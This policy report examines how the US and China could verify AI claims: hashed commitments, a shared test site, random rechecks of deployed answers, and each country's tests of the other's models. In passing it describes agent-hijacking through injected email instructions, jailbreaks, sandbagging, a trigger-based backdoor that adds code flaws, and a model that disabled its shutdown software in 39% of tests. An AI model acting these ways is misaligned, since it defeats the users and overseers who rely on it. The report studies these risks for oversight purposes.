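Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) includes a similar claim among its examples, that the model running on a set of machines has passed certain evaluations. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wants the parties to agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check. Companies would keep their weights, training data and customer data private, and testers would keep their questions private. Amodo builds tools for checking such claims, so it has a commercial interest in governments wanting them. It admits that some of its tools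 work for only one kind of claim, so engineers need governments and companies to decide soon which claims matter most.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to verify what a country declares, including where a model's outputs came from and how it scored on evaluations. They would also have to establish that the country has no undeclared activity in known or hidden data centres. Testing declared models can't solve the problem of a country holding back its best model, which falls under the second task.

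### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

The mechanisms in the wider literature fit fairly easily under the three names that Shih and colleagues use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access". Leading American developers moved in this direction in September 2026, when they promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish what they find. Chinese officials would accept such findings as evidence only if they trusted the evaluator.

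Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These have precedents and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how well they lie. They are probably better at exposing a hidden data centre than a false test score, because building a data centre takes hundreds of workers, any of whom might talk, while three engineers could fake a score by swapping a model file.

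In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For a large model, however, producing this kind of proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, takes far more computing than running the model, so proving every answer this way isn't yet practical. It takes less computing to have the developer commit to its model in advance and then recheck a random sample of its answers.

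Infrastructure means the machines themselves. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do, for confidential analysis later.
- Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the work that the owner has declared.
- Sensors such as power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity that a data centre uses.

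If a data centre's power meters show enough electricity use for 10,000 busy chips, but its owner has declared work for only 8,000, inspectors have a reason to ask about the other 2,000.

### A hacking test, step by step

The following example combines these mechanisms. The scenario and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an American laboratory claims that its closed model solves fewer than 30% of the problems in a hacking test. Chinese testers wrote the test, which consists of 400 practice networks, and have never shown it to anyone outside China.

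Before the test, each side commits to what it will bring. The laboratory runs its weights file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters that serves as the model's digital fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. VentureBeat's *How to police the AI data feed* explains that an inspector can use this to detect a change without seeing any data or code.

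The Chinese testers hash their networks and scoring rules in the same way, but they first add a long random number and keep it secret. Otherwise the Americans could guess a question, hash the guess and see whether the strings matched. The two sides then exchange strings, after which neither can substitute another file without the other noticing. Finding two different files with the same SHA-256 string would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

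The exchange has to come first because advance knowledge would help either side cheat. The laboratory could train its model to fail questions it had already seen, and testers who had studied the model might pick only the networks it is best at attacking.

The test then needs a site that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" for computations that keep each side's secrets. One option they consider is putting it on neutral ground. Baker and colleagues similarly want small clusters of chips that both parties can physically secure. For this test, a few racks of machines in Switzerland would be enough. Each side could take apart a randomly chosen half of the chips to look for tampering and leave the other half for the test. Engineers from both countries would also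 read the program that runs the test and record its hash.

This follows one of Harack and colleagues' best practices, "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content". Everyone may inspect the building, the machines and the program, and only the weights and the questions stay secret.

On the day of the test, the laboratory and the testers arrive with encrypted drives. The machines, whose only outside connection is a cable to a small screen, decrypt the drives, check that all three hashes match, and run the model once on each of the 400 networks. It breaks into 88 of them, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 26%. The whole interval is below 30%, so the laboratory's claim holds for this test.

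The screen shows the three hashes and the score, and no other information leaves the room. A score between 0 and 400 carries less than nine bits of information, so even a sabotaged program couldn't use it to smuggle out a model with hundreds of billions of weights. If the laboratory didn't want China to know how far below the limit its model was, the screen could show only "below 30%". Afterwards the machines wipe their memory, and guards from both countries destroy the drives.

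| | American laboratory | Chinese testers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings to the site | Encrypted weights | Encrypted networks and scoring rules |
| Inspects beforehand | The building, the machines and the program | The building, the machines and the program |
| Learns | The score | The score |
| Never sees | The questions | The weights |
| Doesn't take home | Transcripts of the attacks | Transcripts of the attacks |

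Under this design, both sides still have to trust the machines. A hidden flaw in a chip could let one side copy the other's secrets, and the side that gets blamed might never know how it happened. Harack and colleagues call a related difficulty the "Who watches the watchers?" problem, and Baker and colleagues also warn about untrusted chip suppliers. Chinese inspectors might worry more about this, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But the American laboratory would have more to lose, because its model may have cost billions of dollars to train, while a stolen test takes months to replace.

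### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

After its score was verified, the laboratory could deploy a more capable model than the one tested. To prevent this, its servers would have to log every answer, along with the prompt and random settings that produced it. Each evening the laboratory would send the inspectors a hash of the log, so that it couldn't change the entries later without detection.

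The inspectors would then pick entries at random. The laboratory would send those entries, encrypted, to the shared site, along with the tested model. The machines there would check the model's hash, rerun the prompts and compare the answers. The inspectors would learn only whether each answer matched, so customers' conversations would stay private.

Suppose a share *f* of the answers really came from another model. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false answer is therefore

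1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the answers came from another model, 300 checks would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The table shows how the chance of catching at least one depends on the share of answers that came from another model.

| Share of answers from another model | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
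|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Three hundred checks are as effective for a billion answers as for a million, so sampling a popular product takes little effort relative to its size. Repeated checks also make detection more likely. If the laboratory replaced only 0.1% of its answers, inspectors who made 300 checks a day would have a 26% chance of catching it on any one day, but a chance of more than 99.9% over a month.

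The formula is reliable only under several assumptions, and a determined cheat would attack each of them.

- The log must be complete. If a server never records its answers, no inspector can draw them. Network taps and power meters are meant to expose such servers.
- The laboratory must not be able to predict which entries the inspectors will choose. They therefore have to draw them after they receive the day's hash.
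- A recheck must always recognise the wrong model. Two versions of a model often give the same short answer, such as "Paris". If a recheck recognised only half of the substitutions, the 95% in the example would fall to 78%.
- Honest answers must always match. In practice, AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes a word. If one honest answer in 1,000 failed to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

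A single mismatch may be a false alarm, so it should lead to more checks rather than an accusation. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control the randomness that can cause false alarms, and Amodo's pilot includes a method for comparing answers despite it.

A more serious weakness is that random rechecks are much worse at policing a secret weapon than a mass-market product. Even a small share of a service's answers can do great harm. If the service gives a billion answers a day and 10,000 of them come from a secret model that helps military hackers, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding one. Inspectors could sample government accounts separately, but no government would want a rival to know which accounts those are. The hackers could also use their own machines. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would miss a couple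 of racks in a military building.

### What exists and what someone still has to build

Engineers could assemble some of this today. The least familiar parts are also the ones that would have to withstand a hostile government.

| Part of the scheme | State of development |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | In everyday use |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could start soon, with precedents elsewhere |
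| Security features in AI chips | Some are common, but not yet secure enough against a rival state |
| Rechecking answers, with network taps | Amodo has a pilot in progress |
| Power meters that account for a data centre's work | Proposed, with technical problems unsolved |
| A test site that both countries have inspected | Proposed |

Amodo is building its pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also describes how Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited attackers to defeat it. A government pays for the attackers, who control the test plan and publish the results even when the equipment fails. This gives better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, but a rack is very small compared with a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

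Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that companies will learn to train large models across many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Baker and colleagues also think that states could eventually verify such rules. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but they expect that a cheater could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances considerably.

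Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent authors. Neither group has built the system it describes. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a more recent overview, also concludes that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". It was written by a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily for the research, but it is dated 1 December 2026, so it is a useful sign that the past year brought no breakthrough.

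A shared test site would need to use post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that a quantum computer couldn't break, from the start. Cryptographers expect hashes like SHA-256 to survive such a computer, but it could break many of the digital signatures that identify chips, which would let a counterfeit machine pass as a trusted one. *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the US government and eight technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography.

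### A verified score from a weak test

A genuine score can come from a bad test. In the Swiss example, all 400 networks might involve web servers, while the model is best at attacking the controllers in power stations. The 22% score would then be accurate but misleading, and the hashes and guards would lead people to trust it more than they should. Baker and colleagues write that even if inspectors can prove a model scored below a limit, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the danger.

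There are good reasons to doubt current tests. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that many evaluations of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the Oxford report, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that results are very hard to apply outside the setting of the test.

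The best reply is that a site built for one test can run another. Baker and colleagues point out that, whatever rule inspectors want to check, most of the work is establishing which model, data and code a developer used. If the 400 networks turn out to be too narrow, the testers can bring better ones next year. This is a good reason to start building the site early, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide this month whether a 22% score is reassuring.

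Having a rival write the tests would also help. Chinese testers have good reason to look hard for dangers in an American model, whereas a company that writes its own test has a reason to go easy. But the Chinese testers might count harmless behaviour as a successful attack, and the laboratory couldn't object to questions it had never seen.

The testers could address this worry by hashing each question separately and revealing a few after the test. If the laboratory chose 30 of the 400 questions at random and 10% of the 400 were faulty, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty question, by the same formula that applies to rechecked answers. The 30 revealed questions would no longer be secret, but the testers could replace them.

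Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* calls for governments to test models against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". The article, written by someone who runs an AI company, wants the US government to publish some evaluations alongside its classified ones. Public questions would let any scientist judge a test's quality. But they suit this case poorly, because the laboratory wants a low score and could train its model to fail questions it had seen. A mixture might work, with public questions to show what the test is like and secret ones to produce the score.

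A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because its developer trained it to or because it recognised the test. The testers could check for this by fine-tuning it inside the room on a few hundred worked solutions, committed by hash like everything else. A large jump in the score would be suspicious, but a modest rise would prove little, since the model might have learned from the examples. Harack and colleagues class sandbagging as an open-ended challenge, which is fair, because a developer could also train its model to resist the fine-tuning.

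Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limit by tracking chips instead of relying on test scores. A model can't distort a chip count by deliberately underperforming, but the count reveals little about what a particular model can do. If developers learn to train more efficiently, a model within the limit could become dangerous. The proposal would also halt the advance of dangerous AI, which is far more than either government has agreed to discuss.

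### Who would build it

The official dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September have no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). By mid-November, even the proposed system for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

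The research has some support in both countries. Dong, at Tsinghua, argues for it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up technology that would allow agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also want to extend the US lead over China, partly to strengthen the US negotiating position. The Chinese government might reasonably question whether equipment designed with that aim is safe to install.

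Shih and colleagues therefore consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Waiting for a political agreement before developing them could be a mistake. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles, developed towards the end of the Cold War, widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. New verification tools could do the same for AI, although copies of a model file are harder to count than missiles.

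Engineers could try out a shared test site with an open-weight model. They could hide a worthless file among the weights and another among the test questions, and invite a team from each country to steal them. If either team succeeded, the engineers would learn where the site leaks before a company brought a proprietary model there.

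## What each country can already test of the other's models

American and Chinese testers already examine each other's models, mostly without asking permission. The Americans see more because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

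The most striking results concerned security. In an agent-hijacking test, the tester hides an instruction in material that an agent reads while doing a task for a user. For example, an agent summarising a user's email might read a message that contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on American frontier models. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

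Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". According to NIST, CAISI had also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and it later compared the "CCP alignment score" of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with other models' scores. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept that score as a safety measure, so a joint test would probably have to leave it out.

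In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The scores below show where the difference came from.

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
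| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly kept up on the first two benchmarks but fell well behind on the other three, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Training on public questions, deliberately or by accident, could explain part of this pattern but not all of it, since the hacking challenges are public too. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't choose them because DeepSeek scored poorly on them.

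To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^1.15), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

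Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrated on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from work for a technical novice to work for an expert with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

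CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Both institutes reported their results by matching each Chinese model to the closed American model it most resembled.

| Chinese model | Test | Performs like | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
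| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Estimates of how far China trails therefore range from four months to about eight, depending on the test. For GLM-5.2's hacking ability, though, the American and British testers arrived at the same comparison using different tasks. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

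GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's models had a year earlier. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried ever succeeded, and the model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused the ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The 2025 finding about hijacking concerned DeepSeek's models and does not hold for Chinese models in general.

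### What testers did with the weights

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented, so Z.ai couldn't watch the test, collect the questions or swap the model between runs. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. Such tests are also affordable. UK AISI estimates that one full run on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

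The testers had less freedom with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. CAISI and the British institute tested it together and reported on 23 July, before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

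They still learned a good deal. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result on that benchmark, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Its overall score was 32%, and The Decoder gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two American models did so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for one success and six successes overlap slightly (roughly 2–40% and 31–83%), so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

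Neither institute used the weights as aggressively as an attacker might. CAISI left every model's refusal training in place and didn't try abliteration, which means editing the weights to remove refusals. It warned that its safeguard results therefore show only how easily people can misuse the models through prompts. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models as a result. A few simple retries got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals.

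The comparison of safeguards also favours the American models. CAISI tested them with the developers' filters switched on, as the public would use them, but tested the Chinese models without any added filters, as a company would run them on its own servers. Testing without filters gives a fair measure of the risk from a downloaded model. However, CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have filters, and it acknowledges that the results there could differ. A Chinese official could reasonably object to describing the finding as a comparison of the two companies' products.

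Testers can miss some dangers even with full access to a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Suppose a model writes sound code unless the prompt names a particular power company, in which case it adds a security flaw. Testers who don't know the trigger could run thousands of prompts without finding the flaw.

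### Chinese tests of American models

The best-documented Chinese test of American models appears in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025), which evaluated 18 models, nine of them American, eight Chinese and one French. Four of the American models were versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. The other five were closed: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini.

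The lab lists those five as proprietary and gives no size for any of them, so its testers could have had only black-box access. They also didn't test the most capable closed models of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available when the evaluation ended on 10 July 2025.

The evaluation covered seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. For most of these risks, the lab rated each model green, yellow or red. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring, should add safeguards to a yellow one, and should stop developing or deploying a red one. No model was rated red, and none was rated yellow for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were rated yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the lab couldn't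 rule out a yellow rating for most models.

The lab also found that newer models across the field, not just one country's, were getting worse safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion. Unlike Lutnick, it didn't present its results as a contest between nations, and it called AI safety a global public good. A joint report could more easily adopt this framing than CAISI's.

Testers in both countries already use some of the same software. Shanghai AI Lab ran many of its general tests on a Chinese platform, OpenCompass, and others on Inspect, the British institute's free software. CAISI also used Inspect for its agent tests of GLM-5.2. Testers in Shanghai and Washington could therefore exchange a practice task as an Inspect file without first agreeing on whose software to use.

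Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, released in February 2026, adds harder hacking scenarios and tests whether one model can persuade another. It also examines agents that drift into unsafe behaviour as they extend their own memory and tools. It covers five risks but leaves out collusion and biological and chemical weapons. The omission of biological weapons is unfortunate, because they are among the subjects experts most often recommend for cooperation between the US and China.

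Chinese testers don't always get special access to Chinese models either. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua, published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or private access, so the group used the public interface. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. An American team could repeat all of these tests, but a Chinese team might not be allowed to run them on an American model.

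OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. A Chinese laboratory may still be able to reach an American model through an intermediary, but it depends on someone else's account and can't be sure which version it is testing. The developer might also treat the test as a breach of its terms.

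### Chinese access to Mythos and Fable

The contrast in access is greatest for Anthropic's Mythos. American officials have run Mythos Preview with Anthropic's outer filters disabled. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the benchmark for building attacks from known flaws, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

Anthropic had a good reason, because testing whether Mythos can attack a network requires a version that will attempt the attack, and the same version could be used against a real network. The developer could supervise the session, but it would then see the Chinese testers' questions. The problem remains even if the purpose is defensive, because a model that finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software is equally useful for repairing the flaw and for exploiting it.

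The US government added a legal barrier in June 2026 with an export control order on Mythos and Fable, another of Anthropic's models. A company can reverse its own refusal, but under an export control it may need a licence to give a foreign tester access. Any agreement on reciprocal testing would therefore have to include the officials who grant licences as well as Anthropic.

Such restrictions give only temporary protection. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground*, wrote at the end of June that Zhipu was closing the gap in cybersecurity while Washington tightened its oversight of advanced models. If UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, which it tested in April, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills by about the end of 2026. But UK AISI cautions that Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and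 that open-weight models may not repeat it on the same schedule. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that this caution was justified.

### The distillation dispute

Even without Mythos, Chinese testers could learn a lot from an ordinary American model if its developer welcomed them. The accusations of distillation make this less likely. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation of 8 September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Beijing called it groundless.

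On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese ones. A week later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that several Chinese laboratories reject the claim and that Anthropic had introduced defences against distillation in October.

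Published test results can't settle whether a model copied American models' answers. A model might do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones, much as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, either because it copied many of those answers or because its developer trained hard for the best-known benchmarks. Records of which accounts sent prompts to the American models would be better evidence, and the American companies hold most of them.

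A developer could easily mistake a serious evaluation for distillation. UK AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a short hacking task, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks could use 875 million tokens. Ten runs on the simulated network, at up to 100 million each, could add another billion. If an institution in China ran these tests on an American model, the developer could see the institution use almost two billion tokens on hacking tasks and keep the model's answers.

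A low limit on tokens would make the test much less useful, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got further into the network as they used more. The testers would do better to register their accounts and tell the developer in advance how many tokens they will use. They could also agree to keep only the scores and a small sample of transcripts. This wouldn't stop a dishonest laboratory from making copies, but a known account with a fixed number of tokens is easier to watch than thousands of anonymous ones. The two sides would also need a written exemption for the test, or Anthropic's new defences might cut it off halfway through.

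### China's draft controls on model weights

American testers may also lose some of their advantage. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of advanced AI models, including their weights. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, analysed the draft in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

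- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The largest known Chinese training runs were about a fifth of that size.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (weights). By ChinaTalk's count, four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a mainstream public evaluation of overall performance, safety, use or some other quality.

The last condition could apply to many models, because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. Since the draft refers to foreign testing organisations as well as domestic ones, a good result in an American test could conceivably help make a Chinese model subject to licensing. A developer that wanted to keep publishing its weights would then have a reason to avoid scoring well in CAISI's tests.

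It is less clear whether publishing weights for anyone to download would count as an export. The ministries already require companies to register exports of the listed technologies while they finish the rules. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so American testers could keep working on the models they have. If China refused licences for later ones, CAISI would have to test them through an interface, as Chinese laboratories test American models now.

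### What an equal exchange would require

Equal access doesn't have to mean that American companies hand over their weights. For its capability tests, CAISI used the American models through an interface with the outer filters disabled, and it didn't alter the weights of the Chinese models it had downloaded. A Chinese institute could run the same tests on GPT-5.5 if OpenAI gave it a similar interface. The institute couldn't study the model's internal workings or retrain it, and it would have to trust OpenAI not to change the model between runs, whereas CAISI has its own copy of GLM-5.2. But it could still get most of the kinds of results that CAISI has published about Chinese models.

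The table sets out what each design would add to the access that testers already have.

| Design | New access to American models | New access to Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | None | None |
| Common standard that each country applies at home | None for foreigners | None for foreigners |
| Joint exercise on open-weight models | None | None, while developers publish their weights |
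| Foreign tests of the public product | Approved accounts and an exemption from limits on distillation | Accounts for the developers' own online services |
| Foreign tests of what a model can do | An interface with the filters disabled, and possibly an export licence | Access before the weights are public, or to models that stay closed |
| Verified score from a shared site | Encrypted weights at the site | The same, for closed or unreleased models |

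The first three designs could start without a new decision about access. They include the proposals by Sheehan, by Knight and Singer, and by MacCarthy and Schonander, as well as an exercise like Castro's if it used open-weight models. They would also include the Liccardo–Kiley bill if negotiators agreed on a standard that each country applied to itself. None of these would let a Chinese tester examine the best American model.

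The more demanding designs would require China to offer something that American testers can't download. Early access is the obvious candidate, since nobody can recall published weights. CAISI and UK AISI examined Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its launch and the planned release of its weights, but completed only part of their usual programme. If Moonshot had given them a month and a version they could run in full, their findings might still have influenced the decision to publish.

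The United States could begin with an older closed model. On UK AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5, so a Chinese team that tested Opus 4.5 with its filters off would probably gain little hacking ability that it couldn't already get by downloading GLM-5.2. Anthropic would first have to check that the same was true of biology and other sensitive subjects. The trial would show whether registered accounts and a fixed token budget work, without putting Mythos at risk.

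## What joint tests already carried out have shown

Allied governments have tested models together, and so have rival companies. Their teams sometimes got quite different scores from the same model because of choices the testers had made. Access to a model would be of little use to American and Chinese testers if they couldn't agree on what it had done.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests? | Which models did they test? | What access did they have? |
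|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK test, late 2024 | The two governments' AI safety institutes | OpenAI's o1 | An early version without all its safeguards |
| Network pilot, autumn 2024 | Institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Published weights |
| Network test of agents, 2025 | Singapore for fraud and leaks; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking | Two anonymous models in each part | One closed model; the others were open |
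| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, summer 2025 | Each company tested the other's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini; Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | The public interface for developers, with some filters relaxed |

### The US–UK test of o1

Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) examined its skills in hacking, biology and software development. According to UK AISI, the two institutes had already tested a version of Anthropic's Claude together. Each institute ran its own tests on o1, and they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

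To test hacking, the American testers used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and gave o1 ten attempts at each. It solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best older models. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On the easiest group, o1 solved 79% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. The two sets of results could lead readers to different conclusions about which model was the better hacker.

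Neither difference is large enough to show whether o1 is better than the older models. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that an older model solved, and the two best older models solved 14 each. If o1 and one of those two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the same model would solve all four challenges on which they differed, which is also the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. The British testers also judged that o1's scores were within the margin of error of the best older models' scores.

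The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but their time with it was limited, and they warned that ordinary users would probably find ways to get better performance from it. Their report's summary gives o1's score on apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges as 46%, while the detailed results give 36%. Allies can resolve such a discrepancy by email, but opponents of a US–China exercise could present one in its report as evidence of manipulation.

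Even these close partners didn't publish everything. The British institute withheld its biology results, and OpenAI left both institutes' findings out of its own safety report on o1. The American institute also asked specialists from the National Security Agency to review transcripts of the hacking attempts, which a Chinese developer is unlikely to accept.

### The international network's pilot

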